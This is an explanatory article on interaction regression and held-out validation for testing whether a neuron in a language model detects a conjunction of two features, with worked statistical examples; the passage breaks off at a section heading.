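# Testing whether a neuron detects a conjunction of features: interaction regression and held-out validation

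## What a neuron responds to, and what is meant by a conjunction

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often try to describe a network by stating what its neurons respond to. For some neurons, one property of the input seems to be enough. For example, a neuron in a language model may be active on French text and nearly inactive on other text. For other neurons, two properties seem to matter. Such a neuron may respond to each property separately and add the responses, or it may respond specially when both are present, which makes it a detector of their conjunction. Interaction regression is a statistical method for distinguishing these two cases. It predicts the neuron's activation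 from the two properties, once by addition alone and once with an extra term for their joint presence, and compares the predictions on data not used to fit them.

Anyone who wants to describe or edit a network through its neurons needs to know whether a neuron detects a conjunction or just adds its responses to separate features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Rescaling one neuron's activation changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of their 50 questions. How precise such an edit can be depends on how accurately the neuron has been described. Suppose an engineer tries to change what a model outputs about Michael Jordan by switching off a neuron labeled "Michael and Jordan together".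 If the neuron instead adds its responses to the two names, the edit also disturbs the model's processing of every other Michael and every other Jordan.

### The neuron and its activation function

The standard equation for a neuron in a hidden layer (a layer between the network's input and its output) is

activation = g(w·x + b).

Here x is the list of numbers from the previous layer, and w is a list of weights, one for each number. The product w·x is the sum of each number times its weight. Adding a constant b, called the bias, gives the neuron's pre-activation, w·x + b, which the activation function g turns into the activation. Training sets the weights and the bias, which then stay the same for every input.

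*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and no bias. Its pre-activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the example has a pre-activation of about −3.02, so its activation is 0.

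Many language models use a smoother function, the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU, defined as GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) introduced the function and explains that it weights its input by magnitude, whereas ReLU gates its input by sign. GELU maps pre-activations of 2, 1 and −1 to about 1.95, 0.84 and −0.16. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) treats Φ(z) as the probability that the input exceeds a random threshold. Fixing the threshold at zero gives ReLU, and other threshold distributions give other common functions.

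The pre-activation, which is the expression inside g, is additive in x. If two properties of the input each contribute a fixed amount to x, each also contributes a fixed amount to the pre-activation, whatever else is present. Any non-additive response must therefore come from g or from how earlier layers computed x.

The equation is a simplification for many recent models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of the same input, pass one through a smooth activation function and multiply the result by the other. One such design, SwiGLU, is standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Multiplication is a second way to compute a conjunction, because if one sum carries A and the other carries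 B, the product is zero unless both are present. But a gated neuron need not detect a conjunction of two different things. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose two sets of weights point in nearly unrelated directions but still seem to represent the same concept, which they call double checking.

### Features and their labels

A feature is a property of the input that may explain a neuron's activation, though the field has no agreed definition. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) define it as an interpretable property that most humans would recognise. They labelled more than 100 features in text, including the language of a passage, the part of speech of a word and the presence of particular compound words. For images, Feucht and Bau explain that researchers can use a separate segmentation model to mark where a concept such as fur or an aeroplane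 appears. Most labels are yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, but some are numbers, such as the length of a sentence.

The choice of examples matters as much as the label. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a dataset that contains only people's names, some of them politicians. No analysis of this dataset can distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for political content in general, because the only political examples in it are people. Similarly, to learn how a neuron responds to features A and B, a researcher needs inputs with only A, only B, both and neither.

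Whether a response counts as a conjunction also depends on which features the researcher starts from, so the question is always about a specific pair of features. For example, "social security" can be treated as one feature, the name of a government programme, or as two features, the words "social" and "security" in a row. A neuron that is active only on the phrase detects a conjunction only if the two words are treated as separate features.

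### One neuron as an AND gate

A single neuron can exactly detect the conjunction of two features, A and B, each coded 0 or 1. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs such a neuron as ReLU(A + B − 1). Its pre-activation is 0 when only one feature is present and 1 when both are. The table compares this neuron's response with four others.

| A | B | Follows A: ReLU(A) | Adds: ReLU(A + B) | AND: ReLU(A + B − 1) | OR | XOR |
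|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An OR response is 1 when at least one feature is present, and an XOR ("exclusive or") response is 1 when exactly one is. Those two columns have no formula because no single ReLU neuron that receives only A and B can produce them. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) proves this as follows. The output must be 0 when neither feature is present, so the bias b cannot be positive. The output must be 1 for each feature alone, so each weight equals 1 − b. With both features present, the pre-activation is then 2(1 − b) + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2, but OR requires an output of 1 and XOR requires 0. An exact OR or XOR response to A and B therefore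 needs an earlier layer or another activation function.

Trained neurons are rarely this neat. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found that small networks trained on logical formulas compute a soft version, ReLU(A + B − b), in which b need not be 1. If b is 0.5, each feature alone gives 0.5 and the two together give 1.5. The neuron responds to single features, but its response to both exceeds the sum of its separate responses by 0.5. If b is 0, the excess disappears and the neuron just adds the two features. GELU also softens the threshold, since GELU(A + B − 1) gives −0.16 with neither feature, 0 with one and 0.84 with both.

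A conjunction can be defined by degree, as a response to two features together that exceeds the sum of the responses to each alone. In the strict case, the neuron responds only when both are present. Many neurons are somewhat active even when both features are absent, so the usual measure, the interaction contrast, corrects for that baseline. The OR and XOR columns are not conjunctions by this definition, because the joint response is less than the sum.

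### Four claims behind one description

"This neuron detects A and B" can mean four things. The weakest claim is that the neuron responds only to A, and B tends to occur with A in the data. The second is that the neuron adds the two, with a fixed contribution from each. The third is that the neuron computes the conjunction itself. Its pre-activation is still a plain sum, and the activation function turns that sum into a conjunction, as in the AND gate. The fourth is that an earlier layer has already computed the conjunction, and the neuron receives it as an input and passes it on, perhaps amplified.

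There is good reason to expect the last possibility. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays, and considered a neuron for basketball players that receives the first name and the surname as separate contributions. Its pre-activations for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must have the same sum as its pre-activations for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because both sums include the same four names and count the same bias twice. If the neuron is active for both real players, that sum is positive, so at least one of the mixed names must also have a positive pre-activation. One ReLU neuron therefore cannot be active for both players and inactive for both mixed names when it receives the names separately, but it can if earlier neurons have already turned each full name into its own signal.

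The team found evidence that many of the neurons that contribute to the answer relied on conjunctions from earlier layers. Such a neuron can have the same four responses as an AND gate, so a table of activations can't show whether it computes the conjunction or reads it from earlier layers. Distinguishing the two requires tests on pre-activations and earlier layers.

### Why the most activating examples cannot decide

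A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. This fails for conjunctions because a neuron that adds A and B also reaches its maximum when both are present.

In an invented dataset of 1,000 inputs, 50 contain both features, 200 only A, 200 only B and 550 neither. The 50 most activating inputs for both the adding neuron in the table and the AND gate are those with both features, at activations of 2 and 1 respectively. A researcher who compares the two lists will find the same inputs in each. To see how the neurons differ, the researcher has to look at the 400 inputs with only one feature, where the adding neuron's activation is 1 and the AND gate's is 0.

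Scoring the description does not help if the score uses only the same highly activating inputs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that when human raters judge a description by these inputs, its fit to the remaining inputs does not affect the result. In the invented dataset, the descriptions "A", "B" and "A and B" would all get the maximum score for both neurons.

Looking only at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can also miss a real conjunction. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of a language model that were active on "social security" but mostly inactive on pairs with just one of the two words. This is good evidence of a conjunction because it includes the single-word cases. But unrelated phrases activated these neurons even more strongly, so a list of top examples might not contain "social security" at all. For another neuron they studied,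 16 of the top 20 examples from a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe", although the neuron also responded to "prime factors" and many other phrases.

The list of top-activating examples also depends on the corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that, for many neurons in the language model BERT, the top sentences shared a consistent pattern within each dataset, but the pattern changed from one dataset to another. Top examples can still easily suggest which pair of features to test, but the test needs the whole range of activations.

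### Explained variance and held-out data

To use the whole range of activations, a researcher writes a rule that predicts the activation from the features, and measures its error. Fitting the rule means choosing its parameters to minimize the sum of squared errors on a set of examples. The usual score is explained variance, or R², which is one minus the ratio of the rule's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the mean activation. A perfect rule scores 1, a rule as accurate as always predicting the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

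An invented example with eight inputs and one feature shows the arithmetic. In the first half of the data, the activations are 1 and 3 without the feature, and 5 and 7 with it. The best rule predicts the average of each group, 2 and 6. Each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. Always predicting the overall mean of 4 gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. R² is therefore 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

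That score overstates how well the rule predicts, because it was computed on the same four activations used to set the rule's numbers. In the second half, the activations are 1 and 5 without the feature, and 5 and 9 with it. The same predictions of 2 and 6 now have a total squared error of 20, against 32 for the mean of this half, so R² falls to 0.375. The second half is held-out data, meaning examples used neither to fit a model nor to choose its terms. The second condition is easy to break. If a researcher tries fifty pairs of features and keeps the one that scores best on the second half, that half is no longer held out, even if no model was fitted to it.

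With so few examples, the result depends heavily on which ones are in which half. Cross-validation reduces this problem by holding out each part of the data in turn for scoring. When the rule is fitted on the second half, it predicts 3 and 7 and scores 0.6 on the first half. The two held-out scores average about 0.49, while the two scores on the data used for fitting (0.8 and 0.5) average 0.65. Researchers more often use five or ten parts than two, fitting on all but one and scoring on the one left out. The Google DeepMind team used a related method for classifiers that predicted an athlete's sport from the model's internal state. They fitted each classifier on 80% of the names, scored it on the other 20%, and repeated this with ten random splits because the small dataset made any single score noisy.

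## The additive model, the interaction model and the coefficient that separates them

The rule in the last example predicted a neuron's activation from one feature. With two features, there are two rules to compare. The additive model gives each feature a fixed contribution:

y = b0 + b1A + b2B + e

Here y is the activation, A and B are the features, b0 is the prediction when both features are zero, b1 and b2 are the contributions, and e is the error. The interaction model adds the product of the two features:

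y = b0 + b1A + b2B + b3AB + e

Statisticians call b1A and b2B the main effects and b3AB the interaction term. If the features take only the values 0 and 1, the product AB is 1 only when both are present, so b3 raises or lowers the prediction only for those inputs. The best-fitting values of b1 and b2 usually differ between the two models.

### What b3 measures

Two binary features give four kinds of input. Let m11 be the mean activation with both features, m10 with only A, m01 with only B, and m00 with neither. The interaction model predicts b0 for neither, b0 + b1 for only A, b0 + b2 for only B, and b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 for both. Four coefficients can match any four numbers, and the prediction with the smallest squared error for a group is the group's mean. Least squares therefore makes each prediction equal to the corresponding mean. It follows that b0 = m00, b1 = m10 − m00, b2 = m01 − m00,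 and

b3 = m11 − m10 − m01 + m00.

This is the interaction contrast. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* explains that epidemiologists use this name for the same sum, with disease risks in place of activations. The Google DeepMind team applied it to neurons and called it the non-linear excess. It equals the joint response minus the two single responses, with the baseline m00 first subtracted from each of the three. It is also a difference of differences, (m11 − m01) − (m10 − m00), which is the effect of A when B is present minus its effect when B is absent.

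For the AND gate, the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For OR it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for XOR it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The adding neuron gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and a neuron that follows A alone also gives 0. Softer versions of AND fall between 0 and 1. ReLU(A + B − 0.5) gives 0.5, and GELU(A + B − 1) gives 0.84 − 0 − 0 − 0.16 = 0.68.

The interaction coefficient can be positive or negative. Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2012), in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, give the example of a doctor who considers two symptoms. If each symptom alone is a moderate indication of a disease but the two together make the doctor confident, the interaction is positive. If the second symptom adds nothing to what the doctor learned from the first, the interaction is negative.

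Different kinds of response can produce a positive contrast. Neuroscientists use the term nonlinear mixed selectivity for any interaction in a cell's response to two variables. Taylor and Xu (2024) point out in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* that a cell that responds to only one combination of features is just one form of it. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 1 when both features are present, 1 when neither is, and 0 when only one is. Its contrast would be 2, twice that of the AND gate, even though it responds just as strongly when both features are absent as when both are present. A strict AND requires a positive b3 and values of b1 and b2 near zero, so it helps to check the four means as well as the contrast.

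### Why the main effects stay in the model

The regression needs the main effects of A and B because a model with AB alone can have a nonzero coefficient when there is no interaction. Such a model makes one prediction for inputs with both features and another for all the rest. Suppose the four kinds of input are equally common and the neuron adds, with an activation of 0 for neither feature, 1 for either feature alone and 2 for both. The model then predicts 2 for the joint inputs and 2/3, the average of 0, 1 and 1, for the others. Its coefficient on AB is 4/3 and its R² is 0.67, even though this neuron has no interaction. A neuron that responds only to A, with an activation of 1, would get a coefficient of 2/3. With the main effects in the model, b3 is 0 for both neurons.

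According to Bien and colleagues, statisticians usually include a product term only if the features in it also have main effects. Strong hierarchy requires both main effects, and weak hierarchy requires at least one. Bien and colleagues take one argument for this practice from the statisticians McCullagh and Nelder. The effect of A in the interaction model is b1 + b3B, so leaving out b1 assumes that A has no effect exactly when B is zero. There is seldom a reason to believe this if B is a variable such as temperature, whose zero is an arbitrary point on the scale. If B is a feature coded as present or absent, zero means absence, and the assumption is part of what a strict AND means. It is then a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it requires estimating b1 and checking whether it is close to zero.

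### Centring and graded features

Since b1 and b2 depend on where zero is, they change when a researcher centres the features by subtracting each one's mean. Let p and q be the means of A and B, which for binary features are their frequencies, and let A′ = A − p and B′ = B − q. Then AB = A′B′ + qA′ + pB′ + pq, and the interaction model becomes

y = (b0 + b1p + b2q + b3pq) + (b1 + b3q)A′ + (b2 + b3p)B′ + b3A′B′ + e.

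The coefficient on the product is still b3, and every prediction is the same as before, so R² is too. But the coefficient on A is now b1 + b3q, the effect of A at the average value of B instead of its effect when B is absent. For an AND gate whose features each have a frequency of 0.5, this coefficient goes from 0 to 0.5.

This makes it risky to judge a feature's importance from its main effect alone. *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions* (2014) writes one model in three codings, and the same main effect has a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1 depending on the coding. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) uses real data to regress reading scores on mathematics and social studies scores. The main effects are statistically significant without the interaction term, lose significance when it is added, and regain it after centring. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*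 (2026) reports its interaction models with and without centring, and notes that centring has the further benefit of reducing the correlation between the product and its component features.

Centring the features does not change b3, but rescaling them does. If absence is coded as −1 and presence as 1, the coefficient on the product is a quarter of the interaction contrast, so it is 0.25 for AND and −0.25 for OR. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses a centred coding like this to show that AND and OR are both XOR plus main effects. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation multiplies b3 by the product of the two standard deviations. For two features with a frequency of 0.1, this changes an AND gate's b3 from 1 to 0.09. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) gives formulas for converting main effects back to the original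 units, and it is sensible to convert b3 as well before comparing it across pairs of features.

With graded features, b3 is the change in one feature's slope for each unit of the other. Suppose, for example, that A is 1 for French text and 0 otherwise, B is the length of the sentence in words, and the fitted model is y = 0.2 + 0.5A + 0.01B + 0.03AB. Each extra word adds 0.01 to the activation in other languages and 0.04 in French. The coefficient of 0.5 is the effect of French at a length of zero words, which no sentence has. If the average sentence has 20 words, centring B changes this coefficient to 0.5 + 0.03 × 20 = 1.1, the effect of French in a sentence of average length.

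Whether a graded model appears to have main effects can depend on the choice of zero. Lengerich and colleagues consider the function A + B + AB, which equals (A + 1)(B + 1) − 1. The two forms make identical predictions, but the first has two main effects and an interaction, while the second has only a product of the shifted variables and a constant.

### How much of a perfect AND the additive model explains

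Suppose a neuron is a perfect AND gate, y = AB, and the two features are independent, with frequencies p and q. The identity behind centring already divides its activation into parts:

AB = pq + qA′ + pB′ + A′B′.

When the features are independent, A′B′ is uncorrelated with A′ and with B′. The first three terms are therefore the best additive model, and A′B′ is what it cannot explain. The variances of the parts are

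- q²p(1−p) for the A′ term
- p²q(1−q) for the B′ term
- p(1−p)q(1−q) for the product.

They add up to pq(1−pq), the variance of a variable that is 1 with probability pq and 0 otherwise. Dividing the last part by the total gives the interaction's share of the variance:

(1−p)(1−q) / (1−pq).

The additive model explains the rest of the variance. If both frequencies are 0.5, the interaction's share is 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 and the additive R² is 0.67, even though the additive model is wrong by 0.25 on every input. It predicts −0.25 when neither feature is present, 0.25 when only one is and 0.75 when both are, while the actual activation is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If both frequencies are 0.1, it predicts only 0.19 when both features are present, and its R² drops to 0.18.

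The same method works for any response to two independent binary features. The three variances are (b1 + b3q)²p(1−p), (b2 + b3p)²q(1−q) and b3²p(1−p)q(1−q). The table lists the additive R² for several responses when the two features are equally frequent and there is no noise.

| Response | b3 | Additive R², p = q = 0.1 | Additive R², p = q = 0.5 | Additive R², p = q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
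| Soft AND: ReLU(A + B − 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| OR | −1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| XOR | −2 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Addition | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A high additive R² therefore does not rule out a conjunction. A perfect AND of two common features gives 0.95, and the soft AND, which Adler and colleagues found in small trained networks, gives about 0.95 or more in all three columns. Unequal frequencies can also produce a high additive R². If A has a frequency of 0.9 and B has a frequency of 0.1, the additive R² for an AND is 0.90, because A is nearly always present and AB is almost the same as B. However, b3 is the same at every frequency.

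In practice the interaction gain will be even smaller, because other things also affect the neuron's activation. If the two features together account for only 20% of the variance in its activation, an AND at frequencies of 0.5 has an interaction gain of 0.2 × 0.33, or about 0.07.

Geneticists have long argued about what such shares mean. A recessive trait is an AND because it appears only when both copies of a gene are the recessive variant. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, give variance formulas for a single gene. For a recessive variant of frequency r, these formulas reduce to an additive share of 2r/(1+r), the same as for an AND gate at p = q = r. Hill and colleagues also reviewed data on animals and human twins, and found that additive variance typically makes up more than half of genetic variance and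 often nearly all of it. They concluded that interactions between genes are unlikely to generate much interaction variance. In a simulation in *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, interactions between genes generated almost 50% of the variation in genetic value, but interaction variance was only 5% of the total.

Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, argue against inferring mechanism from these shares of variance. Least squares assigns as much variance as possible to the additive terms, and the interaction gets only what remains. When they fitted non-additive codings first, those codings also captured most of the variance in most of their simulations, even when the simulated genes acted purely additively. In human height data, the non-additive codings had larger estimated shares than the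 additive one. The same problem appears with neurons, where the product-only regression had an R² of 0.67 on an adding neuron, the same as the additive model gets on an AND gate at the same frequencies.

Whether an additive model is good enough depends mostly on its use. One with an R² of 0.95 may be good enough for predicting activations on similar inputs. It predicts poorly what happens when an engineer adds one feature without the other, because its coefficients are averages over the data. *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS* explains that fitting an additive model does not assume there are no interactions, since the estimated effects absorb them. For the AND gate, the additive model's coefficient on A, which is the estimated effect of A, equals q, the frequency of B.

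### Other ways to write a conjunction

The product-only model is misleading as a first test but useful as a second one. It assumes that the neuron has the same mean activation with A alone, with B alone and with neither, as a strict AND with a baseline would. If b3 is positive and the product-only model predicts held-out activations as well as the full interaction model, which has two more coefficients, the neuron is close to a strict AND. If it predicts them worse, the neuron also responds to single features.

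Replacing AB with the smaller of the two values, min(A, B), tests whether the weaker feature limits the response. The minimum and the product are identical for binary features but differ for graded ones. If B stays at 0.3 while A rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the product rises from 0.15 to 0.27 but the minimum stays at 0.3. A better fit from adding the product to the additive model does not show which of the two describes the response. For two independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the additive model explains 75% of the variance of their minimum, and adding the product raises this to 93%. Distinguishing the product from the minimum requires fitting both versions and comparing them on held-out data.

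A more flexible model fits a separate mean for every combination of feature values. With two binary features, this is the interaction model again, written as four means instead of four coefficients. With three levels per feature, the table has nine means, while an additive model with a free effect for each level has only five coefficients. Comparing these two models tests for an interaction of any shape. To separate the interaction from the main effects in such a table, Lengerich and colleagues move each row's weighted average into that row's main effect, do the same for the columns, and repeat until every row and column has a weighted average of zero. This doesn't change the predictions. The weights are the frequencies of the combinations, so the same table can give different main effects and interactions on another dataset.

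For continuous features, the equivalent model sums a free function of each feature and a free function of each pair. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, simulated a case where the pair function matters. The outcome followed a straight line plus a wave in the first feature, and the second feature, either −1 or 1, determined whether the wave was upside down. A flexible additive model fitted nearly a straight line, because the upright and inverted waves cancel on average. Adding a product term could have recovered only about 15% of the interaction's variance.

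Decision trees can express the hypothesis that B matters only when A is present. A tree splits the inputs on one feature at a time and predicts the mean of each final group. For an AND gate, it can split on A and then split on B only among the inputs that contain A. The evidence for an interaction is a difference in the effect of B between the branches with and without A, because a neuron that only adds the features also leads to splits on both. Trees can also miss interactions. For an XOR of independent features with frequencies of 0.5, splitting on either feature alone does not reduce the error, so a tree that requires an improvement at each split makes no splits.

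### Many features and higher orders

With more than two features, the interaction model has a main effect for each feature and a product for each pair:

y = b0 + Σ bjAj + Σ bjkAjAk + e.

A set of n features has n(n−1)/2 pairs. A hundred features, roughly the number that Gurnee and colleagues labelled, have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, used only 16 features, but their pairwise model had 137 coefficients, compared with 17 for the additive model. They fitted the pairwise model on 256 examples, fewer than two per coefficient, which is so few that the model could easily fit noise.

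Hierarchy can shorten the search for interactions. Bien and colleagues' method ties the total size of a feature's interactions to its main effect. They cite the statistician David Cox's principle that large main effects are more likely than small ones to come with appreciable interactions. The method suits an AND gate, whose main effects after centring are q and p, but not XOR, which has no main effects after centring when both features have a frequency of 0.5.

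Ma and colleagues also prove a general version of the variance calculation. They kept or removed features of a language model at random and measured how its output changed, but the theorem holds for any numerical response, including a neuron's activation. Let each feature be present independently with probability p. The contrast of a single feature is its effect, and the contrast of a pair is the interaction contrast. For three features, it is the contrast of the first two with the third present, minus the same contrast with the third absent, and so on for larger sets. After averaging over the states of all other features, a set of k features contributes

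[p(1−p)]^k × (average contrast)²

to the variance. The proof replaces each feature with (Aj − p)/√(p(1−p)), which has mean 0 and variance 1. Products of these standardised features are uncorrelated, so the response is a sum of uncorrelated parts, and its variance is the sum of their squared coefficients. The coefficient of each product is the average of the response times that product. In this average, each feature in the set enters with a weight of √(p(1−p)) when present and −√(p(1−p)) when absent. The coefficient for k features is therefore the average contrast times √(p(1−p)) to the power k, and squaring it gives the formula.

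For the AND gate at p = 0.5, each feature has an average effect of 0.5 and contributes 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The pair has a contrast of 1 and also contributes 1/16, so the additive share is again two thirds. The theorem requires the features to be independent, which random removal guarantees. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) points out that a product is a pure interaction only if its features are uncorrelated and have mean zero, but features in natural text often occur together.

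The factor p(1−p) is at most 1/4, so each additional feature in a set reduces the weight of its contrast at least fourfold. This is why a low-order model can fit a higher-order conjunction well. For a neuron that responds only when three features are all present, each with a frequency of 0.5, main effects explain 43% of the variance, pairs another 43% and the triple 14%. A regression that stops at pairs would have an R² of 0.86 but no term for the three-way conjunction. If the frequencies are 0.1, the shares are 3%, 24% and 73%, and the same regression would have an R² of only 0.27.

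## Why a gain in explained variance can vanish on new data

On the data used to fit both models, the interaction model never has a lower R² than the additive model. The additive model is the interaction model with every interaction coefficient fixed at zero, so least squares gives nonzero interaction coefficients only when they reduce the squared error. In practice R² nearly always rises, because in a finite sample even a useless product of features has some chance correlation with the neuron's activation.

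The size of this rise is predictable. Suppose a neuron really is additive, with fixed contributions from m features plus random error of variance σ², and a researcher records it on n independent examples. The fitted model has m + 1 coefficients, and each one lets it match a little of the random error. The expected sum of squared residuals is therefore (n − m − 1)σ² instead of nσ². Adding k useless terms lowers it by another kσ², which is a fraction k/(n − m − 1) of what the additive model left unexplained. The expected interaction gain is then about

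(1 − R² of the additive model) × k/(n − m − 1).

### A gain from 190 useless pairs

In an invented example, a researcher has 20 features, 1,000 independent examples and an additive model with an R² of 0.40. The features have no interaction effects on the neuron. They form 190 pairs, and adding the product of each pair to the model removes on average 190/979, or 19%, of the unexplained variance. The expected gain is 0.6 × 0.194 = 0.116, so R² rises from 0.40 to about 0.52.

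These 190 terms make predictions on new data worse. Their true coefficients are zero but their fitted coefficients are not, so they add random amounts to every prediction. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, calculate this extra error for normally distributed features. If a model with p terms is correct, the errors in its coefficients add σ²p/(n − p − 1) to its expected squared error on new examples. This is 20/979 = 0.020σ² for the additive model and 210/789 = 0.266σ² for the interaction model, a difference of 0.246σ². σ² is about 0.61 of the activation's variance, slightly more than the unexplained 0.60 because the additive fit has also matched some noise. The 190 terms therefore lower R² on new data by about 0.15.

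| | Additive model | Interaction model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² on the fitting data | 0.400 | 0.516 | 0.116 |
| Expected R² on new data | 0.375 | 0.225 | −0.150 |

The loss is larger than the gain because the new examples have new combinations of features, an effect that Rosset and Tibshirani isolate. If the new examples had the same 1,000 combinations and only the random errors were new, the loss from the useless terms would be 0.19σ², or 0.116, which equals the gain. The other 0.034 of the loss arises because errors in the coefficients have a larger effect on new combinations. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that, for least squares, moving to new combinations never reduces the expected error.

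The figure of 0.15 is approximate because products of present-or-absent features are far from normally distributed. In simulations with 100 examples and 50 features, Rosset and Tibshirani found the formula very accurate for normal and uniform features but too low for features with occasional extreme values. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, avoids assuming a distribution by measuring how unevenly leverage is spread. An example's leverage is how much its own activation determines the model's prediction for it. Tipton's design efficiency factor is 1 when all examples have the same leverage and falls towards 0 when a few have most of it. Tipton divides the loss of accuracy from estimating the coefficients by this factor, which averaged about 0.75 in a simulation with skewed features. With that value for the 190-pair model, the expected R² on new data would be about 0.17 instead of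 0.22.

With 100,000 independent examples, the same 190 terms would raise R² by only about 0.001. The increase can be much larger when there are few examples per coefficient. Ma and colleagues' pairwise model had 120 products and 256 examples, so even if all the products had been useless, they would have explained about half of the variance left over from the 16 main effects.

If the researcher in the example had chosen one pair in advance and added only its product, the expected inflation would have been 0.6 × 1/979, or about 0.0006. The expected loss on new data is about the same. So if one pair chosen in advance gains 0.05 on the fitting data and nothing on new data, the number of coefficients does not explain the difference. More likely causes are too few joint activations, a few extreme activations, or tokens that are not independent. The pair also may not really have been chosen in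 advance.

### Too few joint activations

The interaction coefficient b3 is a sum and difference of four group means, so its uncertainty depends on how many examples are in each group. Let n11 be the number of examples with both features, n10 and n01 the numbers with only A and only B, and n00 the number with neither. If the examples are independent and the residuals have the same standard deviation s in all four groups, the variances of the four means add up, and the standard error is

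SE(b3) = s × √(1/n11 + 1/n10 + 1/n01 + 1/n00).

The smallest group dominates this sum. Suppose two independent features are each present in 2% of 10,000 examples. The expected counts are 4 with both, 196 with only A, 196 with only B and 9,604 with neither. The sum is 0.25 + 0.0051 + 0.0051 + 0.0001 = 0.260, and the standard error is 0.51s. Estimating b3 from these 10,000 examples is about as precise as estimating a mean from four. If each group had 2,500 examples, the standard error would be 0.04s.

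With a standard error of 0.51s, an estimate of b3 as large as the residual standard deviation s is only about two standard errors from zero. If the features don't interact, chance produces an estimate at least that large about 5% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.1s would take about 260,000 examples. The number of examples where both features are active also varies from sample to sample. When the expected number is four, about one dataset in 50 would have none, and b3 could not be estimated.

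Interactions are harder to estimate than main effects even when the groups are equal in size. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) starts from the fact that, with balanced data, an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large, detecting it equally well requires a standard error one quarter the size, and therefore 16 times the data. For independent features coded as present or absent, the interaction's standard error is 1/√(q(1−q)) times that of one feature's main effect, where q is the frequency of the other feature. This factor is 2 when q is 0.5 and about 7 when q is 0.02.

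Rare combinations also cause problems in the held-out comparison. Tipton calculated the design efficiency factor for a model with 100 examples and ten predictors, including a three-way category. It was 0.949 when the category was split 90/5/5 and 0.843 when it was split 96/2/2. If a category has only one member, that example can't be predicted when it is left out, because no other example contains information about the category. Similarly, if only one example contains both features, b3 can't be estimated without it.

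### A few extreme activations

In a dataset of 10,000, four examples that contain both features cannot change R² much if their activations are ordinary, but they can if one has a very high activation for a reason other than the conjunction. Gurnee and colleagues' "social security" neurons, for example, also responded strongly to unrelated phrases.

In another invented example, neither feature affects the neuron, and its activation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One of the four joint examples contains an unrelated phrase that raises the activation to 60. The mean of the joint group is then about 15, so the interaction model predicts 15 for every joint example. The interaction term removes about 860 from a total squared error of about 13,600, which raises R² by 0.06. In a new sample with four ordinary joint examples, each of their predictions is wrong by about 15. This adds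 4 × 15² = 900 to the squared error, against a total of 10,000, so R² falls by about 0.09.

The usual standard error doesn't reveal this problem. It is calculated as if all four groups had the same spread, which puts b3 about 26 standard errors from zero. But the joint group has a standard deviation of about 30, mostly because of one example. With a separate standard deviation for each group, the standard error is 30/√4 = 15, and b3 is only one standard error from zero. Another check is to remove the most extreme joint example and refit the model, which drops b3 from about 15 to about 0.

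### Tokens from the same document

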